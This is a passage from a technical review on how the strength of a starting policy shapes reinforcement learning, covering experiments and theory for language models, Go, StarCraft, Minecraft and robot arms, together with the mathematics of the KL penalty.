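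A sparse reward is 1 for complete success and 0 for everything else, whereas a dense reward gives partial credit, so the policy can improve without ever having solved the problem. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but three of them contain a correct first step worth 0.1. Those three then have advantages of +1.29, and the other five have advantages of −0.77. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages would be the same if the first step were worth 1. However, the policy is learning to earn partial credit, which leads to a solution only if the partial credit rewards progress towards one.

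### Changing the starting probability by hand

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters by altering it directly. They published the work in August 2026. In their first task a model had to produce one particular film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates" and the words that follow it. They compared three versions of each model:

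- SFT+ had extra supervised training on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were the target quotation and the rest were other lines of film dialogue.
- Base was the model as they found it.
- SFT− had training in the opposite direction, which raised the loss on the target until the model almost never produced it.

They then ran RL with a sparse reward, given only if the answer contained the exact quotation and reduced for extra text. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation. It omits SFT−, because that stayed at 0.00% for every model.

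| Model | SFT+ before RL | SFT+ after RL | Base before RL | Base after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 | 99.6 | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 | 98.7 | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 | 92.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Every model with a starting rate of 3.5% or above ended above 92%, and every model that started below 0.5% ended at 10% or less. Qwen2-7B plateaued for about 40 training steps before its rate rose sharply. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never learned the quotation without SFT+, so size did not make up for a very low starting rate. Qwen3-1.7B reached 10.0%, about twenty times its starting rate, so Clay and colleagues' description of it as having failed entirely is too strong.

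The dense reward was based on how close an answer was to the target quotation, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the quotation. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.0%, but did not improve the models that started at 0.00%. Closeness is also an imperfect substitute for success. After SFT+, Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, perhaps because a near miss received almost as much reward as an exact match.

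The second task was a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The model had to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$, and the answer is 117. The paper uses the label "Base" here for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to mean that Clay and colleagues had not yet modified the checkpoint. Their results therefore can't be used to compare base and instruction-tuned starting points.

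| Percentage correct in 128 samples | SFT+ | Unmodified Instruct model | SFT− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| After RL with sparse reward | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0 |
| After RL with dense reward | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0 |

With the dense reward, the unmodified model went from 3.9% to 92.2%, roughly matching SFT+, given the small samples. But Clay and colleagues built a lot of knowledge of this one problem into the reward. They listed five milestones toward the solution and had a 32-billion-parameter model check for each. Later milestones earned more, from 0.05 for the first to 0.25 for the fifth, to discourage the policy from completing only the early steps. The answer 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. Few training sets have such a detailed marking scheme for every problem.

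The scarcity of complete correct solutions, the explanation given for the stall near 10% with sparse rewards, does not fully explain it. Qwen2-7B started from a similar probability on the quotation, 3.5%, and reached 99.9%. In groups of 8, a success rate of 3.9% would also give about 27% of groups a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to learn from. A correct solution to a mathematics problem may be harder to reinforce than a fixed string because each one takes a different route, but the experiment does not test this.

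Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. Their experiments show this for models that initially produced the target roughly 0.3% to 4% of the time. No model that started at 0% learned to produce it under either reward. In the mathematics task, the SFT− model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6, which they interpret as the model relearning the intermediate steps. However, 0.6 is also the credit for answering 118, a near miss, so the policy may have settled on that answer.

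### What a weak start costs in theory

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that ordinary RL incurs together: generating answers and having them scored. Their measure of the starting policy is a coverage coefficient,

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Roughly, $C$ is the number of answers that one has to draw from the starting policy before a good one turns up by chance. The penalty limits how large it can get, because the best policy then can't be very far from the start. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, for example, $C$ is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

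For the mathematics to be tractable, they assume that training only reweights a fixed list of $d$ features of each response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big).$$

This is like freezing every layer of a network except the last. They also assume that some setting of the weights $\theta$ gives exactly the best policy.

Under these assumptions, they prove that when coverage is poor, any algorithm needs a lot of computation to generate a good response. In the worst case, there is only one good response among very many. An algorithm can search through settings of $\theta$, which takes a number of samples exponential in $d$, or sample from the starting policy until the good response appears, which takes about $C$ samples. The only alternative is to have a fixed fraction of all possible responses scored.

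The number of scored answers, however, need not grow with $C$. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers from the starting policy and collects rewards only when a pair's features differ enough from those of the pairs already scored. It then fits a reward estimate to these scored pairs and uses it to filter further samples. The algorithm still has to generate answers in proportion to $C$, but the number that a person or a slow proof checker must examine depends mainly on $d$. A standard method that scores whatever it samples needs more scored answers as well as more generated ones when coverage is poor.

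The saving comes from filtering during generation. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under a widely used conjecture about computational hardness, no algorithm can achieve this saving efficiently if it explores only with policies of the form above. Adding an exploration bonus to the training objective is therefore not enough in general.

Working token by token can be much more efficient still. The best policy might favour each token at most twice as strongly as the starting policy does, but favour a 20-token response $2^{20}$ times as strongly, about a million. If the algorithm restarts from partial responses, its efficiency depends on the per-token ratio rather than the whole-response ratio, but this version requires a further assumption about the form of the best policy.

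### The base model barrier

Policy gradient methods are closer to what developers run. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse them in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (March 2026) for a similarly simplified model, which generates text token by token from fixed features. Every prompt has one correct response. They also assume a margin condition, under which some setting of the weights scores each correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every alternative when the earlier tokens are correct. The reward is 1 for the whole correct response and 0 for anything else.

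Their positive result concerns prompts on which the starting model already has a reasonable chance. If it produces the correct response with probability $\alpha$, a variant of the policy gradient can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in the worst case. For a target of 95%, the bracket is 120 when $\alpha$ is 1% and 10,020 when $\alpha$ is 0.01%. The starting model enters the proof only as a source of attempts: the trained weights begin at zero, and training draws on the starting model whenever the current policy's own attempt fails.

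The barrier appears when training has to reduce the average error over all prompts. The paper ranks prompts from lowest to highest by the starting model's chance of answering them correctly, and defines the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ as the chance a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way up the ranking. If 5% of prompts have a chance below one in a million, $Q(0.05)$ is one in a million. The model can reach 20% error without learning to answer those prompts, but getting below 5% requires learning some of them, and in the worst case the number of reward queries grows as $1/Q(\varepsilon)$.

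On some prompts the starting model may do no better than picking tokens at random. With $k$ possible tokens and responses of length $N$, its chance of producing the correct response is then $k^{-N}$, so the expected number of samples needed in the worst case is $k^N$, which grows exponentially with response length. In the paper's synthetic task, $k$ is 32 and $N$ is 128, which makes $k^N$ a 193-digit number.

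Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier in this setting. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no pretraining method can guarantee better results than random guessing on the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts without about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples. With slightly more examples, ordinary supervised training reduces the error to $\varepsilon$, so RL can add little.

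A process reward checks the response after every token, so even in the worst case the policy can find the correct tokens one at a time. This takes roughly $Nk$ attempts instead of $k^N$. For the synthetic task, that is 4,096. This is an idealized form of what Clay and colleagues did with milestones, and it assumes a perfect check at every step. How to learn such a check efficiently remains an open question.

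Simulations agreed with the theory. After supervised training, the model's chance of success was below $10^{-12}$ on 4 of the 32 clusters of prompts. A further 4,000 steps of policy gradient with outcome rewards left it at zero on these clusters, while process rewards raised it. The evidence from real models is weaker. On 500 mathematics problems, the post-trained Qwen3-8B did better than its base model over most of the range, but each model failed to solve some problems in 64 attempts. A model with a 4% chance of success fails 64 times in a row about 7% of the time, so 64 failures don't show that a problem is out of reach in the sense of the theorem.

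Both theories describe worst cases, in which practice on solvable prompts may not help with the others. But many real mathematics and programming problems share methods, and a network that updates all its layers can form new features. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that outcome rewards will overcome a poor start with a reasonable amount of training, but they don't show that a particular model will fail on a particular set of problems.

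### Why simple algorithms can be enough

A strong starting policy also affects which algorithm a developer needs. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that PPO's extra components address unstable training, which is mostly not a problem in RLHF. An untrained policy spreads its attempts over a huge number of actions, so its gradient estimates vary wildly and one bad update can ruin it. After pretraining and SFT, only a few tokens are likely at each step, so the estimates should be much steadier.

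They tested this by changing or removing parts of PPO. One setting controls how far the algorithm relies on the critic's predictions instead of the final reward, and reward fell steadily as that reliance grew. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. They also tried REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline, and a variant, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several answers and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. Apart from a constant factor, RLOO's advantages are the same as GRPO's before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

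The table shows how often GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred each method's answers to reference answers. The first column covers summaries of online posts, and the other two cover a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Pythia and Llama are the underlying models.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
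| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The simpler methods performed better throughout, but PPO may have been badly tuned in the Llama dialogue runs, where the gap was largest. Its answers there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE. More importantly, the standard setup started every policy from an SFT checkpoint. Ahmadian and colleagues did not run the same algorithms from weak starting policies, and took that contrast from earlier work.

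Their explanation also implies that the concentration of probability that keeps the updates steady keeps rare correct answers out of the sample. A starting policy that is strong in their sense can therefore make RL stable without giving it anything new to reinforce.

Later practice supports Ahmadian and colleagues' case for dropping the critic. GRPO has no critic and gives a whole response a single advantage, much as they recommended. The theory of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also supports this, since their near-optimal method is a form of REINFORCE with neither a critic nor a baseline. Clipping is still used, though, and both *Part I* and the 2026 paper on sample difficulty describe GRPO with PPO's clipped objective. Clipping makes sense when developers reuse each batch for several updates, because the policy then moves further from the one that produced the answers than it did in Ahmadian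 and colleagues' experiments. GRPO's popularity doesn't show that simple methods work because of a strong start. A direct test would have to run the same algorithms from starting policies of different strength.

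## Evidence from games and robots

In games and robotics, researchers can see what imitation contributes by comparing RL from random weights with RL from a cloned policy. They cannot make this comparison with language models, because a model with random weights would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding.

### Go with human games

AlphaGo was first trained by imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained that one with plain policy gradient updates. The second network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a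 loss. It came to win more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

In match play, AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, exploring possible continuations before committing to one. At each position $s$ in the tree, the search follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

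$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average evaluation of the move so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $P$ is the probability that a policy network gives it. Suppose two moves look equally good but the network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. The search tries the second move only after about 50 visits to the first. At a probability of 0.0001 it would take about 5,000.

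The human-move network worked better than the RL network as the source of $P$, even though it lost most of the games between them. Silver and colleagues presume that people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the formula, since a network that is nearly certain of one move almost removes the others from the search.

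RL contributed more through the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained this network on human games, it memorized the outcomes, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the RL network played against itself, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The finished program used the imitation-trained network to propose moves and the value network trained on the RL network's games to evaluate positions.

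### Go without human games

DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started from completely random play instead of learning from human games, beat the published, champion-defeating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, it generated 4.9 million games in three days and passed its predecessor after 36 hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, where it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours, again from random play.

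The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, so the program could easily play millions of games and look ahead without error. Self-play addressed the sparse reward, because a beginner playing its own copy wins about half its games and so always has successes to learn from. Looking ahead through search finds stronger moves than the network proposes unaided, so AlphaGo Zero trained its network to predict the moves its search had chosen. This is still imitation, with the program's own search as the demonstrator.

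AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win shows that human games were unnecessary, but not that they did harm. AlphaGo Zero also had a different network design and search procedure from its opponent, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games.

### StarCraft and the uses of human data

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map and choose from an enormous number of commands. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games. DeepMind (2019) reported in January that this imitation-only agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a gold-ranked human, in 95% of games. AlphaStar then trained with RL in a league, a population of agents that played one another. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started only from agents trained by supervised learning. The final version ranked above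 99.8% of active players.

AlphaStar kept using human data after the imitation stage. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a policy that also receives a statistic $z$ summarizing a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings. Training rewarded the agent for following that strategy, and a KL penalty kept it near the imitated policy. The AlphaStar team removed parts of the system, measured the loss in playing strength, and found that human data was critical. Agents trained without any were far weaker, and starting from the imitated weights alone did not give the full benefit. Self-play provides evenly matched opponents in StarCraft, as it does in Go, but that was not enough to replace demonstrations. A useful StarCraft strategy takes thousands of coordinated commands, whereas a random Go player sees every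 legal move and soon finishes a game. A StarCraft agent that never builds a certain kind of army also gives its opponents no practice against it.

### Minecraft from random weights and from a clone

The cleanest comparison of starting points comes from Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to learn from online videos, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. They paid people to play while software recorded their inputs, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They used that network to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behavioural cloning.

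The RL task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned reward for each item along the way, from logs through stone and iron to diamonds. Even the first step, collecting a log, takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacks half the time would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

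| Start of RL | Reward reached | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks; never reliably collects logs |
| Cloned from all the video | Near 13 | Mines iron ore and makes furnaces, but never smelts iron |
| Cloned further on early-game video | 25 | Makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same early-game clone, without a KL penalty | Stalls after 100,000 episodes | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

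The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players given the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of episodes, though they made the diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12%. Baker and colleagues attribute the middle result to coverage, since the general clone was probably too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had all the materials.

The KL penalty mattered because many skills bring no reward at first. The cloned policy was trained on demonstrations of players using furnaces, so it may have some latent ability to smelt iron, but it can't use that ability until it has collected stone, fuel and ore. Until then, the reward does nothing to preserve the skill, and updates that improve wood-chopping can overwrite it. The penalty preserves these unused skills until they bring reward. It also guides exploration, because in states where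 the agent has not yet learned which action is better, it acts much as a human player would instead of pressing random keys. Baker and colleagues multiplied the penalty's weight by 0.9995 after every iteration, so over roughly 4,000 iterations it fell to about 14% of its initial value, leaving the agent increasingly free to depart from the demonstrations.

The run without the penalty used a lower learning rate, the best of five tried. At the standard rate, it did not even learn to collect logs. The runs therefore differ in two settings, but the lower rate favoured the run that failed.

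A preliminary experiment suggests that a clone's score can be a poor guide to how well RL will work from it. Further cloning on recordings of paid players building a house raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold, while further cloning on early-game video raised it 2.5-fold. RL from the house-building clone did better at first, but the early-game clone overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. The early-game clone may have kept a wider range of behaviour because the web videos came from many players with different aims, while the house-builders had all carried out one short assignment. Baker and colleagues did not test that explanation.

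### Demonstrations in the second stage

Minecraft and StarCraft used the cloned policy as an anchor, but RL can also keep learning from the recordings themselves. Vecerik and colleagues did this when they left human demonstrations in the robot's store of experience. They were adapting an approach from Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Todd Hester and colleagues at DeepMind introduced for Atari games in 2017. DQfD learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, meaning the total reward it expects to follow. Demonstrations leave most actions untried, and a network may give an untried action an absurdly high value. DQfD therefore adds a loss that is zero only when the demonstrator's action $a_E$ beats every alternative by a margin:

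$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E),$$

where $\ell$ is zero for the demonstrator's action and positive for all others. The agent first trains on demonstrations alone, then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own play. New experience never pushes the demonstrations out of memory.

Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues published Demo Augmented Policy Gradient (DAPG) the same year for a simulated robot hand. It first clones the demonstrations, then adds an imitation term to each policy gradient step. The weight of that term shrinks as $\lambda_1^k$, where $k$ is the iteration, so with $\lambda_1=0.95$ it halves about every 14 iterations. The demonstrations have the most influence early on, when the hand rarely succeeds, and little influence later, when copying a person would stop it from finding a better grip.

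*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies large robot models, uses different models to start RL and to guide it. RL starts from a version of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, that has imitated a small set of demonstrations from a motion planner. A reference model trained more fully on demonstrations guides the updates.

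### Why performance can drop when fine-tuning starts

A cloned policy may get worse in its first hours of RL, even with a sound reward and plenty of successes. The usual cause is the value function, or critic. Behavioural cloning doesn't train one, so an algorithm that needs a critic starts with a good policy and a critic with random weights. If the critic were used only as a baseline, it would just add noise. But most actor-critic methods also use its predictions about later states in place of some of the future reward. Random predictions then push the policy in the wrong direction, and the cloned behaviour can disappear before the critic has learned anything. Baker and colleagues found that starting the critic's output layer with zero weights appeared to prevent these destructive updates. The critic then initially predicts zero everywhere, so the first updates depend on the rewards the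 agent receives.

Pretraining the critic helps only if its values are on the right scale. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this problem for critics trained on recorded data that include rewards. Such critics are often deliberately pessimistic, to avoid overrating actions missing from the recordings. Suppose the pretrained policy's usual action is worth 0.6, but the critic rates it at 0.1. Once practice begins, the robot tries a worse action, worth 0.3. The critic learns that value from experience and now rates the worse action higher than the usual one, so the policy switches to it. Performance falls until the critic corrects its estimate of the original action.

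Cal-QL stops the pessimism from pushing value estimates below the value of a reference policy, such as the average return of the recorded behaviour. If that return is 0.5, the pessimism does not push the critic's estimate for the good action below 0.5, so the policy no longer switches to an action worth 0.3.

GRPO avoids this particular problem because it has no critic, but it needs groups that contain both successes and failures.

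### Robot models by number of demonstrations

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. On two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (one arm) and RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms), it varied the number of demonstrations per task before RL. The figures are average success rates in per cent, over four groups of ten tasks in LIBERO and five tasks in RoboTwin.

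| Benchmark | Demonstrations per task | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 100 | 7.3 | 25.4 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 1,000 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| LIBERO | 1 | 48.9 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO | 50 | 91.0 | 99.1 |

With no demonstrations of the task, the model never succeeded during RL and learned nothing, even though its pretraining had included many other robot demonstrations. On LIBERO, RL closed most of the gap between models trained on 1 and 50 demonstrations per task, and the one-demonstration model with RL outperformed the 50-demonstration model without it. On RoboTwin, however, imitating 1,000 demonstrations without RL gave a 28.2% success rate, slightly higher than imitating 100 and then running RL.

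Li and colleagues describe a threshold of initial ability below which RL achieves little. Their clearest case is picking up two bottles, where RL raised the success rate of the model trained on 100 demonstrations only from 1.2% to 4.3%, but raised that of the model trained on 1,000 from 29.7% to 68.3%. The evidence for a threshold is less clear on the other tasks. After 100 demonstrations, their starting rates were all between 7.8% and 10.1%, but their rates after RL ranged from 18.8% to 51.6%. On three of the five tasks, the weaker model gained more percentage points than the stronger one, though it always finished lower. A starting rate near zero therefore suggests that RL will achieve little, but a rate of 8% or 10% is a poor guide to how much RL will improve the model.

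The best of those results, on moving a can next to a pot, may be due to a shortcut. Every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down, but after RL the arm often just pushed it across the table, which Li and colleagues call "pushcut". The reward did not distinguish between the two methods, so RL could favor whichever worked more often. The model had also been pretrained on many other robot recordings, which may have included pushing, so the experiment doesn't show that the movement originated in RL.

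Li and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the algorithm to save memory and allow new behaviour, and they added three measures to widen exploration. They loosened the upper clipping limit, discarded groups in which every attempt had the same result, and raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which gives unlikely actions more probability. Each measure added 10 to 15 points on LIBERO's long tasks. Training worked without the KL penalty that had been vital in Minecraft, probably because a robot practising one short task that it sometimes completes has few unrewarded skills to lose.

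RL also improved policies on physical arms, even though they were trained entirely in simulation. Over four tasks with 50 trials each, average success rose from 17.5% after imitation to 38.5% after RL. On picking up a bottle, it rose from 0 to 14%. RL could improve a policy that failed every trial on the real arm because the practice and rewards took place in the simulator.

### Practice on real robots, and demonstrations without people

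In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method for learning from a robot's own work. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going, and RECAP labels each action according to whether it turned out better than expected. The policy learns to act in line with the favourable label. People still provide the initial demonstrations and take over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, so human examples enter both stages. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, credits this kind of loop as the main way to raise robot models above the level of their human operators. That judgement covers the whole method and doesn't establish how good the starting policy has to be.

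Other teams design the imitation stage to prepare for RL. *WoVR* (2026) replaces the simulator with a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see next, and gives harder tasks more demonstrations so that the clone is good enough before RL begins. To train the world model for its physical robots, the team collected attempts from clones saved at several stages of training, because these clones behave differently and together cover more actions. They started RL from the clone that scored best on the real robot. In the work on posterior behavioural cloning, however, policies with nearly equal scores improved by very different amounts, which suggests that the highest-scoring clone may not be the best starting point.

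Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 try to avoid using human demonstrations of the target task. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) trains a model pretrained on other robots to control a new one, without any recordings of that robot. It uses dense rewards from the simulator because early successes may be too rare for the model to learn from a success-or-failure signal. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) keeps the sparse reward and has an automated teacher, guided by a language model, generate the demonstrations. The paper points out that SimpleVLA-RL and three similar systems all depended on human-collected data for their starting policies. Its own policy still learns by imitation before reinforcement learning, so the paper argues only that the demonstrations need not come from humans.

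### When cloning first made things worse

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is RL with a reward learned from demonstrations. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, and rewards the learner for actions the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL's inventors, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, recommended starting the learner from a clone of the expert to save time.

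In *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) tested this on five simulated bodies. They also tried a combined loss that starts as pure cloning and gradually becomes pure GAIL, with the weight on cloning halved every 10 iterations. Each score is an average over 60 attempts from three training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | Cloning, then GAIL | GAIL with fading cloning loss | Random policy |
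|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 | −327 |
| HalfCheetah | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 | −923 |
| Hopper | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 | 15 |
| Reacher | −86.7 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −136.7 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 | −3 |

Cloning followed by GAIL did worse than GAIL alone on four tasks and tied with it on Reacher. Because there were three runs and the results varied widely, the differences on Ant and HalfCheetah are uncertain, but those on Hopper and Walker2d are far too large to dismiss. Jena and colleagues also cite an earlier group that reported the same result.

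Cloning used only 70% of the demonstrations and kept the rest for validation, and they conjecture that a network trained first on part of the data generalizes less well when it later trains on all of it. That could explain a disappointing final score, but on Hopper the policy lost the skill it started with, falling from the clone's score of 1,776 to the level of a random policy. The policy and the value function shared most of their layers, and cloning does not train the value function, so the value function's early errors could have damaged the policy as well. The paper does not test this. The demonstrations themselves were not the cause, because the fading loss used them from the first step and matched or beat GAIL on every task.

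### Which tasks needed demonstrations

The need for demonstrations depended mainly on whether a policy could reach any informative reward without them. Minecraft offered rewards for small steps, but random key presses did not reach even the first, and a pretrained robot model that never completed a two-armed task had no successes to reinforce. Such tasks need a starting policy that can earn some reward, though it may be possible to get one from a planner or an automated teacher instead of from people. Go did not need demonstrations because every game produced a winner, the rules could be simulated perfectly, and search improved on a weak player's moves. Self-play alone did not remove the need for demonstrations in StarCraft, which involves hidden information and long strategies.

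When the policy already succeeds fairly often, more demonstrations mostly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed, as on LIBERO. On harder tasks, they can also improve the final result, at least within the amount of training researchers have tried.

Demonstrations did harm when they narrowed the policy's behavior before a task that needed variety, or when the switch to reinforcement learning erased what the policy had learned by imitation. The risk of erasure is greatest when the critic is untrained, when a learned reward is still changing, or when the task is long and its later skills earn no reward at first. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and collecting more demonstrations may not help.

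## Holding the policy near what it imitated

The KL penalty that preserved the Minecraft agent's unused skills is also the usual anchor for language models. With the penalty included, reward training on a prompt $x$ maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of departure from it. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and for any one response that logarithm is a sum over tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, choosing that token adds $\log 5\approx 1.61$ nats. At $\beta=0.2$, that costs 0.32 of reward.

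### The best policy under the penalty

Leaving out the prompt, both terms fit under one sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

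$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. The idea is older than language models. In *KL-learning*, Bierkens (2011) worked on control problems whose control cost is a KL divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In this interpretation, training approximates the posterior, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the evidence affects it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as taking the reward to be close to absolute truth.

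Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. An assistant trained this way would tell the same joke to everyone who asked for one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that even perfect exploration and a perfect reward would not prevent it.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence term, not reward maximization, accounts for the method's success. The algebra doesn't establish this, because it only identifies the optimum of the objective, and a finite training run may stop far from it. They also acknowledge that their view doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing $\beta$.

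### What a rare behaviour costs

Suppose one kind of behaviour earns 1 more reward than everything else the model does. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of that behaviour by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 at $\beta=0.2$. If the reference model shows the behaviour 0.1% of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 148 to 999, a probability of about 13%. If it shows the behaviour 20% of the time, the probability rises to about 97% with the same penalty and reward.

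| Probability in the reference model | At the optimum, $\beta=0.2$ | At the optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | Least KL needed for certainty, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.15% | 18% | 11.5 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 97% | 99.98% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | 0.7 |

The weak start stops at 13% because each further increase in probability adds a larger penalty than the last. The penalty per unit of added probability is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have already grown. It equals the reward gap of 1 once the odds have grown 148-fold.

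The last column follows from an exact split of the KL divergence in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). If the reference produces the good behaviour with probability $p$ and the trained policy with probability $q$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}+\text{(changes within each group)}.$$

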